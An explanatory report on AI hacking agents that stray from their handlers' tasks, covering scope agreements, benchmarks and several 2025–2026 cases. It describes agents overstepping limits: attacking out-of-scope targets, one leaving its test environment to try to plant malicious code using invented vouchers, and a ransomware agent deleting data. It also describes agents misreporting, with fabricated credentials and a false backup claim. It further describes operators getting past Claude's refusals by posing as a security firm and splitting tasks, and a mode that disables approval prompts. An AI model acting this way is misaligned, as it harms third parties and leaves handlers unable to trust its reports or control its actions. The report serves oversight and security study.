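# AI agents that stray from their task in offensive hacking, and how their handlers could tell

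## When a hacking agent departs from its task

A hacking agent is a language model connected to software tools that looks for weaknesses in computer systems and breaks into them over many steps, largely on its own. Security firms run such agents against clients who have ordered a test, laboratories run them to measure what a new model could do for an attacker, and spies and criminals run them against victims. Sometimes the agent does something other than the task it was given. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set agents to solve an exercise on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how one of them, trying to solve the exercise, went onto the public internet without being asked to and tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, inventing people to vouch for it. The security technologist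 Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the spirit who grants a wish in a way the wisher never meant.

The handler, or principal, is the person or organisation that sets the agent's task and answers for it. A divergence is any departure, in the agent's conduct or reports, from what the handler authorised or asked for.

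### How a run works

The software developer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Software around the model, called the harness, gives it tools, limits and instructions, starting with a description of its role and task. The model then writes a message, which may contain reasoning (the chain of thought) and commentary, and usually contains a tool call, which is a request to run a command. The harness runs the command and returns the output as text. The model reads that along with what came before and writes its next message. The loop continues until the agent finishes or hits a limit. At the end of a commercial test, the agent writes a report of what it found. A run is one attempt at one task, from start to stop, and the transcript is the record of its messages, tool calls and outputs.

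AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes one set of hacking exercises. The agent had five tools: a command line, Python, two programs for taking compiled software apart, and one for submitting an answer. A run ended when the agent submitted the right answer, when the conversation became too long for the model to take in at once, or when the model had used 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words). If the model wrote a message without a tool call, the harness added a line telling it to continue. AISI had 6,390 runs, most of them between 100 and 800 messages long. Unless a human steps in, the agent makes every choice between the first instruction and the last line of the report.

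### What makes hacking authorised

A penetration test is an attack that a system's owner orders to find its weaknesses before somebody hostile does. Whether a command is legal depends on the agreement with the owner, so testers put that agreement in writing. NIST, the US standards institute, published its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* in 2008 for human testers. The guide advises them to list the systems they may test, by network address, and those they must leave alone, such as a payroll database that the client cannot risk. They should also list forbidden activities, in wording that leaves "no room for interpretation". If part of the client's network sits on another company's machines, that company usually has to consent in writing. A tester who wants to depart from the plan needs permission, normally in writing, from whoever signed it or is in charge.

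Practitioners often split this agreement in two. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Pre-engagement Interactions* uses "scope" for what testers test, and puts how they test it in separate rules of engagement. Under the definition in NIST's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*, those rules let the team carry out defined activities without asking again. With agents it is handier to let "scope" cover both the targets and the methods that the handler has authorised, whether stated or plainly implied. The implied part matters because, as *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) points out, people expect a coding agent not to delete the live database even if nobody tells it not to.

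An agent receives its scope as text. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) prints the prompt for an agent that tested a university's computer science networks. The prompt contains eleven address ranges, a login for use only inside them, and an order not to "access or test any address outside the defined scope". The model reads that order the same way it reads the rest of the prompt, and the wording alone does not block a command to an address outside the scope.

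Laboratories mostly build their own targets to measure how well a model hacks. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising or measuring attacks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses one that imitates a company. The agent has to complete 32 steps, which the designers group into nine milestones, ending with the theft of data from a protected internal database. In smaller exercises, the agent has to retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves it broke in. A program called the scorer compares the agent's answer with the right one and marks the run as a pass or a fail.

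Model developers add their own filters, called cyber classifiers, which block requests or outputs that look like dangerous hacking. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* lists ransomware development among the things the company's filters block. These filters also obstruct hired testers, so Anthropic relaxes them for people it has checked. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires in-house red teams (staff who attack their employer's systems) to confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorises each test in advance. Laboratories often switch the classifiers off when measuring the most a model can do.

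A scorer that only compares answers leaves room for reward hacking, which means earning a high score by a route the task's designers did not intend. An agent might find the flag in a file that the designers forgot to delete. Or, in an example from Caldwell and colleagues' introduction, it might leave its test environment and break into live websites that could hold the answers. Both routes would earn full marks, although using the forgotten file harms nobody and perhaps breaks no rule, while the websites belong to strangers. An unintended route can also be better than the intended one. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a model that failed a flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result.

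### Three forms of divergence

Suppose a chain of garden centres hires a security firm to test its web shop. A tester at the firm, the handler, gives the job to an agent. The agent may attack the shop's server and the customer database behind it. It may read one customer record to prove that it can, but it may not copy records in bulk or change anything. The delivery company whose software connects to the shop is a separate business and is off limits.

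Now the agent finds a password for the delivery company's system while searching the shop's server, and uses it to log in. This is an off-target action, meaning an action against a person or system outside the authorised targets. It is off-target even though the agent was looking for a way back into the shop.

Conduct like this is common enough to show up in small studies. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 40 testers the same eight-hour task on a closed practice network, half of them with an AI agent to help. Fifteen of the 20 testers with the agent strayed onto out-of-scope targets, compared with two of the 20 without it. They call this "overreach", a term used differently below. The same agent working alone made 73 attempts on out-of-scope targets. The study used only one network and one model, so the rates may not carry over to other tests, but the gap between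 the two groups is wide, and the humans in charge were present throughout.

Suppose instead that the agent stays in the garden centres' own database but copies all 60,000 customer records when one would have been enough. This is overreach, which means using methods or access, or causing effects, beyond what was authorised, even when the target is the right one. Overreach can be hard to distinguish from authorised work. In one of Caldwell and colleagues' test tasks, the agent has an ordinary helpdesk account and may try to open a restricted ticket, because the client wants that weakness checked, but it may not reassign the ticket to itself and then open it.

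The agent may also keep to every limit but report that it logged in as the shop's administrator when every attempt had failed. This is a fabricated result, a finding or success that the agent reports, by mistake or to deceive, without having obtained it.

### Misuse, failure and discretion

If the tester wanted the delivery company's data and told the agent to fetch it, an agent that did so would not have diverged. That is misuse, because the handler wants the harm. An agent diverges when it departs from what its handler authorised, even if what the handler authorised is illegal. A criminal's agent can also diverge, by attacking someone the criminal did not choose or by falsely reporting that it stole something. *AI-Cyber Operations*, an article on the national-security law site Just Security, distinguishes the accidents of summer 2026 from operations that somebody ordered, and warns that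 an ordered operation can also hit the wrong people if its operators lose control.

Failing at a task is different from departing from it. An agent that works on the web shop all night, gets nowhere and says so has done nothing wrong. In one odd case, a model in AISI's exercises spent about 30% of its runs repeating that it could not comply, mostly through the tool meant for submitting answers. Anyone who opened the transcripts could see what had happened.

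A scorer cannot make these distinctions, and Caldwell and colleagues designed their benchmark around this problem. In each of its 30 tasks, the flag lies outside the stated boundary, so any agent that passes must have crossed it. An agent that fails may have held back, lacked the skill, or crossed the boundary without getting the flag. Of 1,440 runs with a stated scope, 227 passed and were therefore violations. A second AI model read the transcripts of the failed runs and judged another 331 to be violations. A human expert disagreed with 14 of 50 of those judgments, so the model was too strict and the true number among the failed runs is probably nearer 240. In 46 of the 331 runs, the agent had obtained the flag by a forbidden route but never submitted it.

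Handlers also leave choices to the agent on purpose. If the tester writes "start wherever you like" and the agent begins with the shop's search box, it is using discretion the tester gave it. In Yu and colleagues' survey, 60 of the 159 people who used AI for penetration testing mostly set the goal and the limits and left the steps to the agent. Twenty-six of those 60 named straying from scope or safety limits among their most frequent problems, a higher share than among people who worked in any other way.

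It can be hard to tell where an agent's discretion ends. In one session of the same study, the agent listed some possible next steps, including testing a network outside the scope. The participant picked that one, and the agent took the choice as authorisation. It carried on even after it recognised that the network was not on the original list. Under NIST's rule for human testers, the choice did not authorise the test, because the participant had no power to widen the scope. Still, the agent did what the participant had selected, and a fair reader could put much of the blame on the participant.

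### Mistakes and lies

An agent can file a false report without meaning to deceive. The garden centres' server might return a page that looks like the administrator's, and the agent might mistake it for the real one. In a worse case, the agent notes in its reasoning that every login failed but reports success anyway. Handlers need evidence like that to call a report deceptive, and they seldom have it. Two reports in Yu and colleagues' study contained errors that could have been careless. One described a suspected weakness as an account takeover, though nobody had demonstrated a successful login, and the other attributed stolen passwords to the wrong machine.

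Human testers also overstate their results. Experts rejected 25.5% of the findings submitted by participants who had the agent, some because they were duplicates rather than false. The study's averages imply a rejection rate of about 19% for participants without it. The agent's help made the reports somewhat less reliable and much longer.

Sometimes the false information comes from the target. In *ATOBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran agents 450 times against a practice website. In half of the runs, they altered some of the site's responses before the agent saw them. For one of three weaknesses, the agents responded with a median of 14 extra actions, but none of the agents ended with a properly supported finding. A large number of actions is therefore poor evidence that a run was sound, and a reader can learn little from the final report about how the agent weighed conflicting evidence.

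In all these cases, the tester has a report with a claim about an administrator's account that reads the same whether it is true, mistaken or a lie. The client is about to spend money because of that claim, so somebody has to check it against the actual system. Anthropic's guide gives the example of a booking agent that says "Your flight has been booked", where the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. If the claim is false, the cause then matters, because a mistake about one login leaves the agent's other claims roughly as credible as before, whereas a deception casts doubt on everything else it reported, including its reasoning text.

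### What a handler can look at

A handler who wants to know what an agent did has four sources of information.

- The agent's report is the quickest to read, and the agent wrote it.
- The transcript, including the chain of thought, holds the tool outputs, which can contradict the report. AISI uses transcripts to find out whether a model misreports its progress or omits something important. They are laborious to check, though: the 20 assisted testers in Yu and colleagues' study left 2,250 files, with the support for a single finding often scattered across several. The reasoning can also be thin. Two models that AISI had set to reason at length scarcely did so.
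- Network and system logs are the records that machines keep of traffic, logins and commands. NIST recommends recording every command in a test with its time and tool, partly so that testers can answer accusations later. It was network monitoring that first alerted AISI's staff in July 2026.
- Complaints from outsiders come from people who know their own systems and nothing of the agent's instructions. If the delivery company rings the garden centres to ask who has been in its files, the tester learns about the intrusion after the fact, and only because somebody at the delivery company was watching.

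## An espionage agent that reported credentials that did not work

Spies who use an AI agent depend on its reports as much as hired testers do. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, discovered that a group it calls GTG-1002 was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into other organisations' systems. According to the company's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group worked for the Chinese state and went after roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It got into a handful of them. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, describes the group's link to China more cautiously, as a "likely China nexus".

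Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this sort of work. The operators got around that by claiming to work for a legitimate security firm doing defensive testing. They also built a framework that split each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless individually. The break-ins were misuse, since the operators wanted them, but Claude departed from their wishes in what it reported back.

### What the operators decided

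Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed the other 10 to 20% of the effort. An operator chose a target and started the framework, then came back at what Anthropic's shorter announcement puts at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per campaign. The full report describes three kinds of decision:

- whether to move from looking at a target to attacking it
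- whether to use stolen credentials to get further into the network
- which data to take out and keep.

In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described another, earlier check. Claude listed everything it had found that belonged to the target, then waited for a person to review the list.

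These reviews were short. In one example from Anthropic, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a weakness, preparing an attack and carrying it out. A person spent two to ten minutes reading Claude's findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude worked in a stolen database for two to six hours, and a person spent five to twenty minutes deciding what to remove.

In ten minutes, an operator could learn which system Claude proposed to attack, what weakness it reported, and whether the target was worth attacking, but could not retrace four hours of commands. The framework had a component that confirmed through a separate channel that an attack had worked, so operators had some evidence for that claim besides Claude's report. They depended on Claude much more for stolen credentials, which it collected, tried on one internal service after another, and matched by itself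 to the services they opened. To know whether an entry on the resulting list was real, an operator would have had to open the tool outputs or try the credential.

Claude also kept running files of the services, credentials and data it had found, which the operators used to resume work after a break. Anthropic has evidence that the group later passed its access on to other teams. Anyone who picked up those files would have been relying on any false entries in them.

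### What Anthropic says about the false reports

In the full report, Anthropic writes that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". For example, Claude claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work and presented public information as a critical discovery. The announcement is milder. It describes Claude as having "occasionally" invented credentials or mistaken public information for secrets, and does not use the word "frequently".

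Anthropic did not publish a count of Claude's claims, the rate of false ones, or a transcript of one. It also does not say whether Claude had tried the bad credentials before reporting them, or whether its reasoning recorded a failed login. Words like "fabricated" and "hallucinated" describe only Claude's output, so an outsider cannot tell whether the false claims were mistakes or lies. Anthropic does say that the operators had to validate every result carefully, which it considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

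The two examples call for different checks. An operator can test a credential by trying it, which usually settles the matter in seconds, although a password that worked in the morning may have changed by the afternoon. Checking a "critical discovery" takes longer. A search may show whether the information is public, but somebody still has to judge whether it matters, which depends on what the spies' sponsors wanted and already knew. An operator could automate the credential test, but judging a discovery requires a person who understands the purpose of the operation, or at least a very good description of that purpose.

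### Doubts about the autonomy claim

Many security researchers did not believe Anthropic's account, or thought it was exaggerated. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quotes Dan Tentler, who runs the security company Phobos Group, asking why attackers would get what they want from a model 90% of the time when everyone else gets "ass-kissing, stonewalling, and acid trips".

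Tentler misreads Anthropic's figure, which is the share of the work that Claude did, not its success rate. Most of the roughly 30 targets apparently held out. Claude also hallucinated for the attackers, reporting credentials that did not work. As for refusals, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, which tested agents on a university network, found that standard Claude Code refused the job, but the researchers' own harness met no refusals with the same underlying model. So a group that puts work into its harness and prompts can get more out of a model than an ordinary user does.

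The low success rate is a better objection. Ars Technica asked how useful the saved labour was if so few attacks succeeded, and whether a more conventional operation would have done better. Anthropic has no comparison between the two kinds of operation.

Other critics complained that they could not check the report's claims. Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the traces (such as network addresses) that let defenders search their own systems for an intruder. The researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed this out and added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the report "marketing guff" in BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). BleepingComputer asked Anthropic technical questions and got no answers. Within a day of publication, a columnist in SC Media noted that disclosures like this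 usually come with statements from victims, work with government agencies and analysis by independent researchers. Klein replied in CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with organisations that have information-sharing agreements with it.

Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that it had not said which tasks AI had really sped up compared with standard tools, where the model had hallucinated, or how often people had to step in.

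Anthropic could answer part of this from its records of Claude's inputs and outputs. At the peak, several requests arrived per second, far too fast for a person to dictate each command. (Anthropic first announced "thousands of requests per second" and corrected the figure the next day.) But conventional scanning software is also fast, so speed alone does not show how much of the thinking Claude did. Anthropic's report that Claude sorted stolen data by its intelligence value is better evidence of that.

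Anthropic's records would not show work the operators did elsewhere, such as testing a credential by hand or spending a week deciding whom to attack. Klein said that people had built the framework and that this was the hardest part of the system. He also said the group mostly kept office hours and took weekends off, which is what one would expect if the work stalled until a person approved the next step.

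Anthropic also does not say whether its estimate of 80 to 90% counts hours, commands or something else. In its two timed examples, people accounted for at most 14% of the time, and possibly as little as 1%. The evidence supports the claim that Claude chose and ran most of the individual steps, but not that the campaign hardly needed people. Klein did not claim that it hardly needed them. He called the campaign "not fully automatic or fully agentic" and guessed that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten.

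Anthropic's admission about false reports is easier to believe than its autonomy figure, because the admission makes the product look worse. Anthropic could also have quantified the false reports most easily, at least for credentials that Claude itself later tried.

### How a few errors fill a report

Even a low error rate can make a report unreliable when there is little to find. In an invented example, a client has 210 systems, 10 of which are vulnerable. An agent finds 9 of the 10 but also wrongly reports 5% of the other 200, which adds 10 false reports. The client receives 19 claims, and 10 of them (53%) are false, although the agent was right about 199 of the 210 systems.

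In general, let *V* be the number of vulnerable systems and *S* the number of sound ones. The agent finds a share *h* of the vulnerable systems and wrongly reports a share *f* of the sound ones. Then

share of claims that are false = *f* × *S* / (*f* × *S* + *h* × *V*).

With the numbers above, the share of false claims is 10 / (10 + 9), or about 53%. If 100 of the 210 systems were vulnerable, the same agent would make about 90 true claims and 5 or 6 false ones, so about 6% of its claims would be false. The share therefore depends on the target as well as the agent, and measuring it on a practice system with many vulnerabilities will underestimate it for a well-maintained network.

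An agent that tries every stolen password on every service should expect nearly all of the attempts to fail. If it misreads even a small fraction of those failures as successes, the list of working credentials it reports will contain many useless entries.

Running the agent again may not help, because later runs tend to repeat the true findings and can keep adding false ones. If a second run finds the tenth vulnerable system but wrongly reports ten more that are not vulnerable, the combined report has 30 claims, 20 of them false.

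### Measured rates of false reports

The most realistic measurement comes from the university study. Justin Lin, Eliot Jones and colleagues had ten professional testers and several agents test the same live network of about 8,000 machines. The professionals had up to ten hours each, and the researchers counted what the agents submitted in their first ten hours. The researchers ran two versions of their own agent, ARTEMIS. The other agents that produced findings were OpenAI's programming agent Codex and a simpler research harness called CyAgent.

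| Who submitted | Submissions | Valid | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Ten professionals together | 71 | 69 | 2 |

One of the five rejected claims from the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS was a duplicate, and so was one of the two rejected from the professionals. Overall, the assessors rejected about a third of the agents' submissions and 3% of the professionals'. ARTEMIS has a component that tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it, but it still missed some false claims.

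Several of the rejected claims resemble the ones Anthropic describes. One version of ARTEMIS reported that a device accepted its factory login, and the other reported that it could reuse credentials on several systems. CyAgent reported exposed credentials on a university machine. The agents rated all three findings critical, but all were wrong. Lin and colleagues found that one kind of false login occurred because the agent misread the server's response. After a failed attempt, the server sent the agent back to the login page with a code that normally means success, and the agent concluded that it had logged in. A person using a browser would have seen at once that the login had failed. The same mistake could explain the bad credentials in the espionage case, though Anthropic does not say what went wrong.

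The study also shows how hard it is to judge how serious a finding is. The better version of ARTEMIS made nine valid findings, and it rated three of them as more serious than the assessors did and one as less serious. The professionals also misjudged severity. One rated a finding critical that the assessors rated low, and another rated a critical finding informational.

That version of ARTEMIS had 2 rejections out of only 11, so its underlying rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to nearly 50%. The professionals may also have had unusually few findings rejected, since unaided testers in the 40-person study described earlier had a much larger share rejected.

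Laboratory studies have more runs, on easier targets. In *From Assistant to Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had three penetration-testing systems attempt 20 tasks each, three times with each of two models, for 360 runs in total. Every task involved a publicly known weakness and asked for a specific piece of evidence, such as the contents of a file. The systems claimed 132 successes. After reading all the transcripts, the researchers accepted 69 and rejected the other 48%. The rejected claims included correct answers that the system had guessed or reached by an unrelated route. In one run, the target returned an error and the agent carried on as though its command had worked.

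The researchers found mistakes of this sort in about 145 of the 291 failed runs, more than twice the number of false claims of success. So in many runs the agent misjudged its progress without claiming success at the end. A handler who reads only the final claims would miss those errors, which can misdirect hours of work.

### Whether newer models still do this

Agents do misjudge success, though how often depends a great deal on the harness. Yu, Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with the newer GPT-5.1 in three systems. In PentestGPT, where a person types in the commands that the model proposes, the share of failed runs with a misjudged success fell from 32% to 7%. In PentestAgent, which works alone, it fell only from 48% to 42%. In EnIGMA, a system designed for flag exercises, it rose from 81% to 90%.

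Later models also make false reports. In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) tested agents on three practice applications with a total of 108 known weaknesses. Most of the team works at Ethiack, a Portuguese security company. Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best overall, and 81% of its findings were genuine after duplicates were removed. Some of the other 19% may have been real weaknesses missing from the researchers' list, although security specialists had built that list over repeated experiments. But these applications have many weaknesses, and by the arithmetic above, a smaller share of the same agent's findings would probably be genuine on a network with few.

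The same team combined the findings from three runs of each set-up. With Sonnet 4.6 in a harness called Strix, this nearly doubled the number of real weaknesses found, and the reports still had fairly few false findings. With the same model in another harness, PentAGI, it added so many false findings that the combined report did worse than an average single run on a score that favours accuracy over coverage.

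Chen and colleagues altered a practice website's responses and tested five models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For one weakness involving a login token, the agents obtained the necessary evidence in 45 of the altered runs and produced a properly supported report in 44 of those. So these models can report faithfully when they have the evidence. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any in these studies, and their rate of false reports may well differ.

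Long operations can also make an agent's reports less reliable. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper by the builders of a testing platform called Inspectra, describes an agent whose final summary did not match the evidence it had recorded three phases earlier. The agent also confidently described files it had never opened, and no software crashed to alert anyone to the errors. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a comparison of automated testing systems, offers a likely reason: over a long test, early details drop out of the text the model can take in, or get lost in the middle of it, and later reasoning relies on incomplete information. GTG-1002's campaigns ran over several days, so its operators would have faced the same risk.

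The handler's instructions also affect how accurate the report is. The undemonstrated account takeover in Yu and colleagues' study of 40 testers came from a suspected weakness in a password-reset function. Another participant, whose agent wrote up the same weakness, told it to state that the attack was incomplete, and it did. That participant also had the agent review its draft, and it noticed inconsistencies, reran the test and corrected the details.

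## Intrusion campaigns in which the agent chose its own targets

In the espionage campaign, people chose whom to attack. Some operators now leave that choice to the agent, which makes it hard to tell whether the agent has strayed, because there is no list of targets to check its conduct against. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published an analysis of the best-documented case on 30 July 2026. A Chinese-speaking hacker based in Zhuhai, who goes by knaithe and KnYuan, sent orders to an agent over the messaging app Telegram. When the first product it attacked yielded nothing, the agent picked another and attacked it.

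### The session of 7 May 2026

The agent used the Chinese model DeepSeek in a free harness called Hermes Agent. The operator had given it a written procedure for querying FOFA, a search engine for machines on the internet.

The agent started with a critical flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications. It downloaded published attack code, found 84 Langflow servers through FOFA and scanned them. Its attempts to break in failed because of how the target was set up. It then wrote: "Deployments small (84 alive), exploitable probably 0. Search for larger-scale vulns." The agent was guessing that none of the 84 were exploitable, since the same note mentions only three servers.

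Next, the agent counted the servers running each of ten product families. It searched the code-sharing site GitHub for attack code from 2026, sorted by how many users had starred it, and weighed the candidates by severity, number of servers and ease of attack. It chose n8n, a program for automating routine work, partly because the attack code had 258 stars. It thought this option "looks extremely promising!" FOFA listed 647,017 n8n servers, 25,209 of them in China. The agent sampled about 100 of the Chinese servers, probed about 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. It failed to break into any of the three, then scanned about 50 more servers without success. The recovered record ends there.

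This was a fairly crude way to choose targets, because stars count how many people have bookmarked some code and don't measure how often the attack works. The agent reread the attack code only after it had started probing n8n servers, and then noticed a condition that none of them turned out to meet. Unit 42 still considers the failure narrow, because servers with laxer settings would have been open to the same attacks.

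The operator had more success working by hand, taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 data-analysis servers. According to Unit 42's summary, the agent's research led it to all seven vulnerabilities in the report, but the detailed list marks five of them as manual work. The log contains evidence of one switch, from Langflow to n8n.

Researchers have the log because the agent, responding to a Telegram command, started a file server in the operator's home directory, where anyone on the internet could read the operator's keys, target lists and session logs. Unit 42 judges that the operator did not intend this, because elsewhere the operator had been careful to empty working directories and switch off logging.

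### Disobedience or discretion

Unit 42 recovered the session's initial task but no later operator input, and its report does not quote the task. Its researchers may know the wording, since Andy Piazza, a senior director there, says in IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* that they could read the instructions the operator passed to the models.

Two other accounts make claims that do not follow from what Unit 42 wrote. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), from a security centre at the University of Texas, says that the operator sent one instruction and walked away, and that no human told the agent to look for something else. A newsletter called industryreport1 says that the instruction was to find and exploit vulnerable Langflow systems. The operator may have sent messages that the researchers did not recover, and did send at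 least one other Telegram command, the one that led to the file server.

The wording matters because the same switch could be disobedience or exactly what the handler wanted. A workable test is whether the handler had already settled the choice, either in words or by plain implication. If so, and the agent chose otherwise, it diverged. If the handler had left the choice open, and the agent's pick served the purpose of the task and respected its other limits, the agent was using discretion that the handler had delegated. The handler's reaction afterwards does not change the answer, since a handler might be delighted with a haul of n8n servers they had never authorised, or annoyed about computing time wasted on an attempt they had never forbidden.

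Here are three orders the operator might have sent, all invented:

- "Find servers you can break into, and get us in." The choice of product belongs to the agent, so dropping Langflow is delegated discretion.
- "Break into Langflow servers and leave everything else alone." The attacks on n8n are off-target actions. All the break-ins would be crimes, but the agent should still have reported failure and stopped.
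- "Use the new Langflow exploit to get us some servers." This order gives a purpose and a method, and does not cover what to do if the method fails. If the operator wants computing power, n8n servers will do. But Langflow servers often hold keys to paid AI services, according to Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, a report by the cloud security company Sysdig. An operator who wanted those keys would have less use for n8n.

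The agent could have asked the operator about the last order over Telegram, but Hermes does not always stop to ask. In a simulation described in DTEX's *i³ Threat Advisory*, Hermes was supposed to send data through Telegram. When that failed, it uploaded the data to a file-sharing site and sent a link. The person running the simulation got the data, but a handler who wanted it kept off other companies' servers would call that overreach.

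Some evidence suggests that the hacker's order was open-ended. Unit 42 writes that the operator "appeared to allow" DeepSeek to narrow the targeting, probably to save computing costs. The procedure for searching FOFA also suggests that the operator expected the agent to find targets. *AI Runs the Hack* (Paganini, 2026) describes an older project in which the same person had DeepSeek sort newly disclosed flaws by how exploitable they were. This is weaker evidence, because the older system only sent alerts, and a person could still decide what to attack. The switch probably fell within the discretion the operator had given the agent, though the text of the order could show otherwise.

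The country the agent attacked may have mattered more to the operator than the product. The agent attacked n8n servers in China, where the operator lives and could most easily be arrested. Unit 42 describes the automated attacks on Chinese systems as indiscriminate and does not say who picked the country. If the operator had a standing rule against domestic targets, the agent broke it about 40 times in one session.

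The file server is the clearest example of something the operator did not want, but it may not have been a divergence either. The agent diverged if the command named a safe folder and it used the home directory instead, but if the command just asked for a file server, the agent used its discretion badly. Paganini blames the attacker for the mistake, whereas Unit 42 blames the agent's autonomy, and it is hard to tell which is right without seeing the command.

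### An agent inside a Thai ministry

The operator in a second case used the same harness but left the agent much less to decide. Between 9 and 13 July, the threat intelligence company Hunt.io and the independent security researcher Bob Diachenko found 585 files in three publicly accessible directories on a server in Hong Kong (*Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*, 2026). Scripts among the files named the ministry's internal systems, so a person had evidently chosen the victim and studied it in some detail.

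The agent examined ministry machines for ways to gain more control over them and listed their files. On the operator's instructions, it went through a directory of documents that included personnel records going back to 2012. Hunt.io found no evidence that anyone copied the documents out. The Record reported that the ministry has not publicly acknowledged the incident.

The operator had switched on Hermes's "YOLO mode", which removes the prompts asking a person to approve dangerous commands. PCrisk's *AI Agents Are Now Running Cyberattacks Unsupervised* notes that a short built-in list of forbidden actions, such as wiping a whole file system, still applies. An operator who switches off the prompts gives up the chance to check dangerous commands before they run, but does not authorize new targets. If the agent had moved from the finance ministry to a hospital, the setting would explain why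 nobody stopped it, but the hospital would still be outside the agent's task.

The published logs don't show the agent doing anything of that kind, but there are only five, and they mostly contain command output. They are weak evidence for Hunt.io's statement that the agent "largely" drove the attack, since a person could have run most of the other tools on the server by hand. The setting meant that nobody had to press a key, but someone may still have been watching.

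### A ransom demand without a usable key

The ransomware case offers better candidates for unwanted conduct. Clark, who directs threat research at Sysdig, reported on 1 July 2026 that an agent had broken into a Langflow server and moved from there to another organisation's database server. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. Sysdig calls the operator JADEPUFFER. The agent sent more than 600 separate pieces of code, many with comments explaining their purpose. After one failed login, it produced a working fix in 31 seconds.

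The operator probably chose the main victim. The agent had an administrator's login for the database server, and Sysdig never saw it steal that login. The operator may have supplied it, though Clark says only that its origin is unknown. Within the victim's systems, the agent seems to have chosen its own targets. It picked "high-ROI" databases to delete and added another because it was the largest.

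*Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach*, a second-hand summary of a case that the firm Gambit Security reported in February 2026, describes a similar choice. Without being told to, Claude identified an industrial control network as valuable and probed for a way in. If the operator had asked for whatever was most valuable, then the operator had left this choice to Claude too.

Three things in the ransomware case could have gone against the operator's wishes:

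- **The key.** The agent generated a random encryption key, printed it once and neither stored nor sent it. Clark concludes that the victim could not recover the records even by paying. That may be too strong. The agent could evidently read the results of its commands, since it corrected its mistakes, so the printed key may survive in a transcript that only the operator has.
- **The payment address.** The Bitcoin address in the note is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation, which the model could have reproduced from its training data. It is also a real wallet with 737 transactions. If the model made up the address, any ransom would have gone to a stranger.
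- **The backup.** A comment in the agent's code says that it had already copied the databases elsewhere before deleting them. Sysdig found no evidence of a copy. If the agent told its operator the same thing, and it was untrue, that was a fabricated result, and the operator had lost the data as a bargaining chip.

Sysdig could not see the agent's instructions or configuration, so it cannot tell which of these actions the operator ordered. An operator who demands a ransom without intending to restore the data has little reason to care if the key is lost.

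Later events give some indirect evidence of what the operator had asked for the first time. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes the operator returning to the same Langflow server with a purpose-built encryption program and the same contact address in the ransom note. This program encrypts each key so that the holder of a matching private key can recover it. The new note contains no Bitcoin address, and victims must write for payment instructions. One would expect both changes from somebody who had noticed the earlier problems and wanted to be paid. But they are weak evidence, because both are also ordinary features of professional ransomware.

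The whole account also rests on one company's research, as Brandefense (2026) points out. But Sysdig makes a reasonably good case that a model was at work. Besides making the quick corrections, the agent acted on text that somebody had planted on the first server, in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text.

### Which operations outsiders get to see

Sysdig saw the commands that reached a victim, but not the instructions that led to them. Unit 42 and Hunt.io saw files on the operators' servers because those servers were open to the internet. Such lapses are common enough to search for, and Hunt.io found 575 results for Hermes output files in publicly readable directories.

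Outsiders sometimes obtain the handler's orders. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes how Cisco's research team Talos collected logs of prompts from attackers' own machines. Such logs make it much easier to test what the handler had decided. But Talos could study only attackers who had left their logs where it could find them, and they may give vaguer orders, or watch their agents less closely, than attackers who remove their logs.

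The hacker in Zhuhai was careless but still left an incomplete record. The hacker had set OpenAI's Codex to store as little as possible, and Unit 42 found no Codex conversations. It did find that the hacker had given Codex access to the directories for developing attacks, and it noted a correlation between those directories and the campaigns that succeeded. The surviving logs therefore show DeepSeek's failures but not any help Codex gave with the successful attacks.

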